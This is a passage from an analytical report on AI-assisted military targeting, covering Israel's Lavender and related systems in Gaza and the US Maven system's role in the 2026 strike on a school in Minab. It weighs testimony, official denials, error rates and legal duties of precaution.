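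In an earlier investigation, from November 2023, Abraham linked the destruction in the first weeks of the war to the Gospel and to human decisions to widen permission to bomb non-military targets and loosen limits on expected civilian deaths. The Gospel's additional recommendations would have had less effect under the old rules.

Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its training data included photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections, according to Fortune (2024). Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target, so the length of the list depends on their choice. At its peak, the list had 37,000 people.

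In a February 2023 presentation, the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for identifying suspected militants. Human Rights Watch believes that it was Lavender or a closely related tool. It used "positive unlabelled learning", which means that the software learned from examples of suspected militants and a population of people whose status was unknown, without any examples of confirmed civilians.

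In a common version of the method, the software first learns to estimate the probability that a person is already on the list of known members. Dividing that probability by the share of all members whom the army has listed gives the chance that the person is a member. If the software gives someone a probability of 0.4 and the army has listed half of all members, the chance that this person is a member is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80 per cent. If the army has listed four-fifths, the chance is 50 per cent. The army can only estimate the share of members it has listed. The calculation also assumes that known members resemble unknown ones, which may be wrong if the army knows most about members who use their phones carelessly.

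In a 2021 book about a similar "target machine", Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, discussed suspicious features such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In a war, people who have never met a militant also change phones and addresses. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. In the last case, the software had attributed the phone's earlier history to its new owner.

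### Twenty seconds a name

According to the same sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. If the sample was 300 randomly chosen names, sampling error alone would put the total between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

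The 10 per cent error rate is a share of the people marked, whereas the NSA's error rates for SKYNET were shares of everyone searched. A developer could use the NSA's method to quote a lower error rate for the same list, about 0.17 per cent, by dividing the 3,700 mistakes by a population of about 2.2 million.

Membership in Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target. The army may attack fighters, but Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed people who did not fight. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) describes Lavender, in military terms, as making "functional characterization assessments" about individuals. An error rate for affiliation with Hamas is weak evidence of how well Lavender assesses a person's function.

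Abraham reported that the army did not require officers to examine why Lavender had chosen a name or to look at the intelligence behind it. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. His sources said officers treated the output "as if it were a human decision".

| Time per name | Time for 37,000 names | Working days for 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts |
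|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 hours | Less than a fifth of a day |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | About 15 |

Spending half an hour on each name would have been a lot of work, but an army with hundreds of trained analysts could have done it within weeks. It could also have reviewed only the people it was about to attack. If the officer's account is typical, the short review was mostly a choice about speed and staffing. But this is one person's estimate, and other reviewers may have taken more or less time.

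Checking that targets were men could catch obvious mistakes, because the armed groups' fighters are men and a woman on the list had to be an error. If half of the 3,700 wrong names had been women's, the check would have removed 1,850 people. But it could not catch the errors that the sources described, which were male police officers, fighters' brothers and men who shared a fighter's nickname. The check would not have improved the model either. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

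### Tracking people to their homes

After Lavender supplied names, the army had to find the people listed. The sources told Abraham that the army usually attacked them at home, often at night with their families present, because they were easier to locate there. One officer said the army bombed homes "without hesitation, as a first option".

The Where's Daddy? system could track many people at once. Officers entered names, and when an alert showed that a person's phone had reached the family home, an officer could propose the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm the details of how it works.

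The army sometimes bombed a house after the target had left, or when he had never been there. Three weaknesses in the procedure help explain this:

- **Delay.** The alert reports an arrival, and hours could pass before the strike. If a man has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in each hour, the chance that he is still there after six hours is 0.9 to the power of six, or about 53 per cent. His sleeping children are much more likely to be there.
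- **The phone.** A relative may have brought it home, or the man may have gone out without it.
- **The place.** If the fix comes from phone masts, it can be 75 metres out even in a city, and an old address may lead to the wrong house.

A second check just before the strike would address much of the problem caused by the delay between locating a target and striking. Abraham's sources said that officers sometimes made no such check. One of them recalled many attacks on houses where the intended target was not at home. Under the law of war, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attackers knew or could reasonably have found out, so the target's absence does not by itself make a strike unlawful. But the duty to take precautions required a further check where one was feasible.

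The sources said the army also skipped the usual post-strike assessment for junior militants to save time. If so, it would often not have learned that the target had been elsewhere, or used the mistake to improve later decisions.

### Estimates and limits of civilian deaths

Before a strike, officers estimated how many civilians it would kill. According to Abraham's sources, the software took the number of people who normally lived in a house and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had evacuated. If ten people normally lived there and half the neighbourhood had left, the software counted five.

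That estimate may be about right on average across a neighbourhood, but it can be badly wrong for a single house, because families tend to leave or stay together. The house may contain ten people or nobody, but seldom five. The method is especially unsuitable for houses the army chose through Where's Daddy?, because a man's return home at night suggests that his household has stayed. The estimate would then be too low for many of the houses the army bombed, even if the evacuation map was accurate.

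The sources also said that the army set limits on civilian deaths in advance. In the first weeks, they said, it allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions it accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters*, that an order issued on 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The lower figure is more credible as a result, because it no longer depends on Abraham's sources alone.

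Twenty civilian deaths per target was a limit and cannot have been the usual result. If the army had killed 20 civilians for each of the 37,000 people on the list, 740,000 would have died, about ten times the death toll that Abraham gave in September 2026. A fixed limit is legally difficult because proportionality requires a judgement on each attack. Killing a low-ranking guard at home brings a much smaller military advantage than killing someone about to fire a rocket, and one number for every junior militant cannot reflect that difference.

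### What *NAZA* added

*NAZA* is named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which the army also uses for the forecast number of civilian casualties. Abraham and his co-director, Rachel Szor, interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The film won the Special Jury Prize at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports that it has been free to watch on the Guardian's website since 7 December.

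The directors' essay *‘NAZA’* (+972 Magazine, 2026) describes an officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its life when he approved the bombing of its home. The sounds included a man talking to his wife, a television, prayer and a crying baby. Phone masts cannot pick up such sounds. Hearing them requires a live microphone in the home, such as the hacked phones the film describes. Goodfriend (2026), in *“NAZA” and Israel’s History of Automated Warfare*, counts spyware among the technologies that have become ordinary instruments of Israeli military rule.

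Live sound could have been a very good check on a phone's location. It can reveal whether the target is speaking and whether children are in the room, and the officer said it did show that a family was there. If his account is accurate, better information did not prevent those strikes. The reason he gave was that "the objective is to destroy". This allegation is graver than that of a 20-second review, because a careless reviewer may not know who is in the house.

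The directors say that targets often turned out to be absent, and they conclude that killing civilians was itself the purpose. If the testimony is true, it is strong evidence that officers knew in advance that civilians would die. It is weaker evidence of purpose, because an officer who expects civilian deaths may intend them or may wrongly consider them an acceptable side effect. One officer's explanation also cannot establish what every commander intended.

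Much of this was already known before 2026. The directors say they published some of the most urgent testimony almost immediately in investigative reports. Abraham and Szor's *נז״א*, the film's Hebrew website, links to several of these reports, including one on the bombing of neighbourhoods that the army knew were not empty. It also links to a report that military intelligence data implied 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That report compared about 8,900 fighters whom the army listed by name as dead or probably dead in May 2025 with a total of about 53,000 deaths. The percentage would be lower if the army's list omitted many dead fighters.

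| Subject | Already public by the end of 2024 | Added by the film |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Six officers in the Lavender investigation, plus other newspapers' sources | 24 soldiers on film, with their identities concealed |
| Home strikes | Tracking to family homes; targets sometimes absent | An officer's account of hearing families before hundreds of strikes |
| Limits on civilian deaths | Up to 20 for a junior militant; more than 100 for a commander | 200 for a senior commander, and a strike with 500 expected deaths |

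The claim about 500 deaths is the most disputed. The army said there was no evidence for it and that nobody could independently verify the interviewee's service or role, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). The army later denied planning any strike with an expected toll "close to that number". In 2024, one of Abraham's sources had said the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths in an attack on the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal. Even if that is right, it does not support the higher figure. Supporting that figure would require a date and a place that others can check.

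### The army's account

The army says outsiders have misunderstood what its tools do. The IDF (2024) describes the Gospel and Lavender as aids to intelligence analysis that make military activity "more precise and effective". It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says analysts must examine each target independently. After the film appeared, the army repeated that Lavender is not a list of targets approved for attack.

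On 11 September 2026 the IDF said that only people select and approve strikes. It also said that it makes unprecedented efforts to limit harm to civilians, while Hamas places fighters and military infrastructure among them. An official gave i24NEWS a fuller account two weeks later, dividing the process into seven stages:

1. Analysts gather and compare intelligence from several sources.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
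3. Planners outside intelligence choose the weapon, the timing and the desired effect.
4. Independent military lawyers assess the plan and can impose conditions or send it back.
5. A commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, then approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Staff check new surveillance or intelligence just before the attack and can cancel it.
7. A separate unit assesses the result.

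According to the official, the film's interviewees worked only in the first stage. An analyst might remember a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis, although planners had since chosen a smaller weapon, changed the timing or received new evacuation data. The official also suggested that the interviewee who spoke of fixed limits had confused permission to kill a certain number of civilians with a threshold for sending the decision to a higher commander.

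The army set out its case formally on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, reports the army's position that its binding directives never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 or 200. The army also said that the directives do not let officers treat an evacuation warning as permission to disregard civilians who stay, and that it assesses the aftermath of strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents as a result.

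The army also criticised the filmmakers for not putting their allegations to it before the first screenings or giving it a copy, and for describing strikes without dates, places or casualty figures, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). It added that the law requires an estimate of civilian harm, so it makes no sense to present such estimates as proof of indifference. That is a fair objection to any argument that rests only on the existence of estimates, but it doesn't answer the allegation that officers approved strikes on minor targets despite high estimates of civilian harm.

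The Guardian disputes that the witnesses saw only the beginning of the process. According to i24NEWS, the newspaper says that some took part in several stages, including final approval, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. The army had not seen the full film when it gave its September account. For its October response, it relied on press reports, the filmmakers' statements and a representative who had attended a screening.

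Several of the army's denials are compatible with the officers' allegations. Abraham's sources said that a person approved each strike on Lavender's targets, after hardly any review. The army's statement that "Artificial intelligence has never independently selected targets" can therefore be true even if a reviewer spent 20 seconds on a name. The two sides do contradict each other on what officers had to verify and whether fixed limits existed.

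The seven stages would not all catch the same mistakes. A lawyer can judge whether a proposed attack on a Hamas fighter is proportionate, and a planner can choose a smaller bomb, but both normally rely on the intelligence officer's finding that the man is a fighter. If the verification in stage two was superficial, later approvals would not correct a misidentification. Stage six could establish whether the man was at home, but it would not reveal that he was the wrong man unless someone checked his identity again.

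### Records that could settle the dispute

i24NEWS notes that the army has not published the number of civilians and combatants killed in the disputed strikes, or how often officers rejected the tools' recommendations. Both figures would help, but the rejection rate would be hard to interpret without the reasons for the rejections. If 10 per cent of Lavender's names were wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject about one in ten, but a reviewer who rejected one in ten at random would produce the same rate without making the list more accurate.

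| Record | What it would show if the interviewees are right | What it would show if the army is right |
|---|---|---|
| Review logs for Lavender names | Decisions within seconds, and rejections mainly of women | Independent evidence in each file, and rejections for mistaken identity |
| Orders on civilian deaths from October 2023 | Routine approval below a number set for each rank of target | A number that decides who must approve, with refusals below it too |
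| Times of home alerts and strikes | Gaps of hours with no new check | A fresh observation shortly before the attack |
| Estimates and deaths for each strike | High estimates approved for minor targets, or deaths far above the estimate | Estimates that fall during planning and come close to the actual toll |

A directive may require commanders to judge each strike individually, but if they approve nearly everything below the threshold, the threshold then serves as permission to strike. Investigators would therefore have to compare the directive with a large sample of decisions, including strikes that the army cancelled.

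The filmmakers could help by giving an independent investigator the dates and places they withheld from the public. That might expose their sources, since few people worked on any one strike. An investigator with access to classified files could protect the sources and the army's methods, but the filmmakers and the army would both have to trust that person.

### Investigations to date

The army says that its reviews of hundreds of incidents provide a basis for "lessons learned". It has not said how many involved a wrong name on a target list or a target who had left home, or whether it disciplined anyone for such an error. But it acted within days in a case outside the Lavender allegations. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen workers whom officers had mistaken for gunmen, and the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. The charity had given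 the army the convoy's route in advance, and six of the dead were foreigners. Families in Gaza whose homes are struck at night seldom have comparable evidence or foreign governments demanding an explanation.

UN-appointed investigators found Israel responsible for genocide in Gaza in 2025 and reaffirmed the finding in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Netanyahu demands criminal probe into Israeli soldiers featured in Gaza documentary* (2026). Israel rejects the accusation, and its army says the specific intent required for genocide never existed. South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel before the International Court of Justice in December 2023.

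The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The allegations centre on the starvation of civilians. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible as superiors, a form of command responsibility, for two attacks on civilians. The warrants are not based on how officers used Lavender. Microsoft has withdrawn some services from an Israeli military unit over surveillance of Palestinians.

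The Israeli authorities' response to *NAZA* has focused partly on the people interviewed in the film. By mid-September 2026 the army was examining whether the film used classified material, and it wanted help from the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. The agency was waiting for a formal request, according to *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* (Yehoshua, 2026). The army also said that its orders require soldiers, including the interviewees, to report any violation of the law they witness.

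On 11 October Netanyahu wrote to the head of the army, the head of the Shin Bet and the attorney general. He told them to "urgently act to discover the identity" of everyone involved in the film *NAZA*, Xinhua reported. He called for prosecutions and for criminal investigations into security offences, defamation and harm to state interests. In Israel the attorney general and the prosecutors decide whether to prosecute, and the prime minister cannot order it, although Euronews' *Benjamin Netanyahu orders prosecution of 'NAZA' documentary interviewees* (2026) calls this an order in its headline. Three days before Netanyahu's letter, a government office gave certificates of appreciation to the makers of a film rebutting *NAZA*, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants*.

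The state has a legitimate interest in protecting secret methods, and some interviewees may have broken the law by describing them. These interviewees also say they took part in serious crimes, so they are possible suspects as well as witnesses. An inquiry into the leak could identify them without examining the strikes they described, and the threat of prosecution gives other officers a reason to stay silent. On 6 December one interviewee, still anonymous, wrote in the newspaper Haaretz about going to lunch after hearing that dozens of people had died.

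## Project Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

The strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children. It began with a mistake about a building, whereas the dispute over Gaza is mostly about people whom the Israeli army may have wrongly marked as fighters. American records still listed the building as a military facility years after it had become a school. The US military was preparing strikes at great speed with a decision-support system called Maven, which reportedly included the building among its recommended targets.

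### Two systems called Maven

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts how the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the project's founders wanted software to search it first. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, replaced it. The name now covers two quite different technologies, which Shabibi describes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), written for Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties.

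Computer vision detects objects in images from drones and satellites. Contractors train a model on pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. When the model processes a new image, it draws a box around each likely vehicle, person or building and attaches a label and a confidence score. Staff set the minimum score a detection needs to appear on an analyst's screen. A lower threshold shows more real targets but also more false detections, such as rocks and shadows.

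The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for commanders. It merges data from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one map, and officers use it to draw up target lists. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the system helped officers identify the most important targets and choose weapons in that war. The Smart System can display what the vision models detect, but it can also recommend a building as a target purely because a database lists it as military.

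From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced Maven's vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In March 2026, within weeks of the Minab strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Smart System a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Every regional command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

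The best-known accuracy figures are for the vision models. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. A single accuracy figure combines missed and mislabelled objects, which have very different consequences. If the software misses a tank, the army loses a chance to strike it, but if it labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher, the driver may be killed. The figures also describe models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the military was using in 2026.

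The published numbers for the Smart System measure its speed. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says the system now receives more than 179 data feeds. According to GZERO Media (2026), it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 a day afterwards. Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process gets faster, although the military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

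*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign against Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. The monthly total averages about 430 a day, less than a tenth of the 5,000 that Maven can reportedly process daily. If these figures are right, officers could have removed any doubtful target from the list without running short of others.

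### Early use in Syria and Somalia

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men in the vehicle and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press.

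Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but a box around a car in a video did not show whether the men inside were fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi. The commander had to decide that in the middle of a raid. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

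Somalia offers more data but a less direct link to Maven. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes there in the two years before December 2017, when Maven arrived at an airbase used by US special forces, with those of the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
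|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), may be partly chance. With numbers this small, a difference of that size would appear about one time in four even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

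Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the Obama-era "near certainty" standard. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on more work. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and deaths without Maven.

To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that drawing significant conclusions about its role is "nigh impossible". Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That is reasonable, though the same data cannot show that Maven made matters worse.

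Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's early models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

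### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 the school appears to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review of the strike.

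An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from the Los Angeles Times.

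The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. The military plans to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The error at Minab was therefore an example of a problem the Pentagon had known about for years.

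In the last days of February 2026, the military received an order for an extensive assault on Iran. Maven cut the work on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. An old entry still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended the school for attack on the first day, according to Bloomberg's account in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

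Middle East Eye, citing the New York Times, reports that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated data. The imagery was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. It should already have shown the walls, the pitch and the playground markings, which were visible in 2018, so its age alone does not fully explain the strike. Either nobody studied the image closely or the people who did accepted the label that came with it.

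The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, during classes. They were Tomahawks, long-range cruise missiles that fly to coordinates set by military staff. There was no drone crew overhead who might have noticed children in the yard. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Children moved upstairs, and a second missile soon struck the upper floor, according to the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, as reported in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

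Accounts of the number of missiles differ mainly because they cover different areas. The UN mission counted two hits on the school and seven detonation points across the school and the base together. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* refers to three missiles hitting the compound. It estimates that 170 to 264 students were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

### The death toll

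Iranian officials and outside investigators have given totals between 156 and 175. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave the highest within two weeks of the strike, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* repeats the state media's figure, and Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's. Airwars (2026) made its own assessment, last updated in October.

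| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren | Shalev |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children | EconoTimes |
| Airwars | At least 157, with at least 95 wounded | Airwars |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Gulf News |
| Iran's UN ambassador | At least 175 | The Independent |

Both outside investigations put the death toll at 157, so this is the best available figure. It is also very close to the prosecutor's total, although the categories Shalev lists (120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) add up to 155. Early totals in a disaster are often too high because people report the same victim more than once or count missing people as dead. These differences don't change the main fact that most of the dead were children.

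### Old data, missing staff and trust in Maven

The officials told Bloomberg that some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the missiles were American. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, which it is not known to possess. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake.

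On that evidence, the cause was an ordinary human failure to keep records up to date. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, takes this view of the command's duty, and told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. His judgement is somewhat more credible because he is criticising his own profession, but as one of Maven's founders he may also be inclined to look for causes other than the software.

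Bloomberg's account in September added two causes: cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. On the orders of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut these staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists looked at the Minab site before the strike.

Such a cut would make checking targets much slower. If a specialist needed 15 minutes to check each of 1,000 targets, the job would take 250 hours. Ten people could finish it in about three working days, while one person would need more than six weeks. At that rate, even a team of ten could have checked the whole list before the war if it had received the list a few days in advance.

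The officials complained that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no such warning about Minab. This form of automation bias differs from the hurried approvals that Israeli officers described. People may skip a check because they assume the software has already done it. The interface can encourage this mistake if a target based on a recent photograph looks the same on screen as one based on a years-old record.

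Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both statements may be true in a narrow sense, because the reported error was in the military's database and the software passed it on. But after the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies that human reviewers have missed. The change shows that such an automatic check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the software was at fault.

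The headline of Erfan's article, that the Pentagon blames AI, overstates the evidence. The Pentagon has published no findings, and Bloomberg's sources described AI as one of several causes in a process where people made the decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he did not cite the inquiry. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

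These explanations are compatible, and the sequence of missed chances helps to show how much each one contributed:

| Chance to catch the mistake | What happened |
|---|---|
| The analyst's note of 2019 | It stayed in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Later reviews of the building | Nobody changed the entry |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target | Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure |
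| A review by civilian-harm specialists | None looked at the site |
| Preparation of the list in Maven | Maven recommended the site and raised no warning |

The first two failures happened before the war, when nobody was preparing 1,000 strikes in a day. Reviewers missed the school several times without that pressure, which suggests that more time alone would not have been enough. They needed evidence from outside the database, such as a recent image, a public map or the analyst's note. A reviewer with an hour but only the old entry to read would probably still have approved the target.

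The wrong entry was the original cause. Maven and the staff cuts mattered later because they removed the people and the time that might have brought in such evidence. How much blame belongs to the software depends on facts that are still secret, including what officers saw on the screen, how long they looked at it and what they had been taught about Maven's checks.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that more automation would help, for example by comparing each target with a service such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This would be an improvement if the map came from a separate source. But the check would fail wherever the public map was also out of date, and officers might then trust a target more because it had passed.

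### Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier American strikes killed civilians because the attackers misidentified their targets, and neither involved a system like the Maven Smart System. In one of them, on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. The intended target was a government building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized.

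The military's investigation found that the crew had taken off early without a full briefing and without the list of protected sites loaded in the aircraft. When they entered the coordinates of the government building, their targeting system pointed at an open field, because the plane had moved away from its planned position to avoid a missile. The crew picked the nearest large building that fitted a description from Afghan forces, which was the hospital. After the plane returned to its planned position, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to their earlier choice. They also sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, which had the list of protected sites but did not notice the match.

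On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, drone operators followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. They had intelligence that Islamic State would use such a car for an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was carrying water containers, which the observers took for explosives. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military defended the strike for more than two weeks, then admitted the mistake after journalists traced Ahmadi's movements that day. An Air Force inspector blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs, and found no violation of the law.

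At Kunduz, people overrode a machine that had the correct target location. In Kabul, analysts had hours of live video, far more than anyone had for Minab, but interpreted each new scene to fit their initial suspicion. Neither slower work nor more human involvement would reliably have prevented these strikes. In both Kunduz and Minab, the military already had the correct information, but nobody compared it with the target in time.

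Maven increases the scale of the problem because staff working from a database can approve hundreds of old entries in a day, while an AC-130 crew can misidentify one building in a night. If one entry in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, a list of 1,000 targets has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one such error. At that rate, a campaign against 13,000 targets would hit about 13 civilian buildings on average.

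Official responses have also differed. After Kunduz the military disciplined 16 people, though none faced criminal charges. It published a long, redacted report within seven months. After Kabul it disciplined nobody but acknowledged the mistake and offered payments to the family. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly in response to Kabul, and created many of the posts that Hegseth later cut.

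### Testing the strike against the duty of precautions

The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty to take precautions, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so soldiers under fire may take fewer precautions than staff planning an attack in advance. The treaty also requires attackers to presume that a building such as a school is not being used for military purposes if there is doubt. At Minab, however, the officers may have had no doubt, because the entry listed the building as military.

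The United States had ample opportunity to check the target at Minab. The building was stationary and had been in the records for years, and the United States chose when to begin the campaign. The time pressure came from the order to strike so many targets at once. A recent commercial image would have shown a school, and a search of the second intelligence tool would have turned up the analyst's note. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip target vetting before strikes on the first day of a campaign.

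A commander cannot personally inspect 1,000 buildings and has to rely on intelligence staff. The law judges individuals by the information reasonably available to them, and the commanders had no access to the 2019 note. This is a stronger defence for an individual officer than for the state, which had the note and knew that its databases were not connected. On the facts reported so far, the United States probably failed to take feasible precautions. The unpublished inquiry could change that judgement if it shows that someone checked the site using recent evidence before the strike.

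The UN fact-finding mission went further in a September 2026 report, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's reasoning that the military deliberately aimed at the building after failing to verify what it was. Some news reports shortened this to a claim that the United States had deliberately attacked a school. The mission called the failure to verify "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly.

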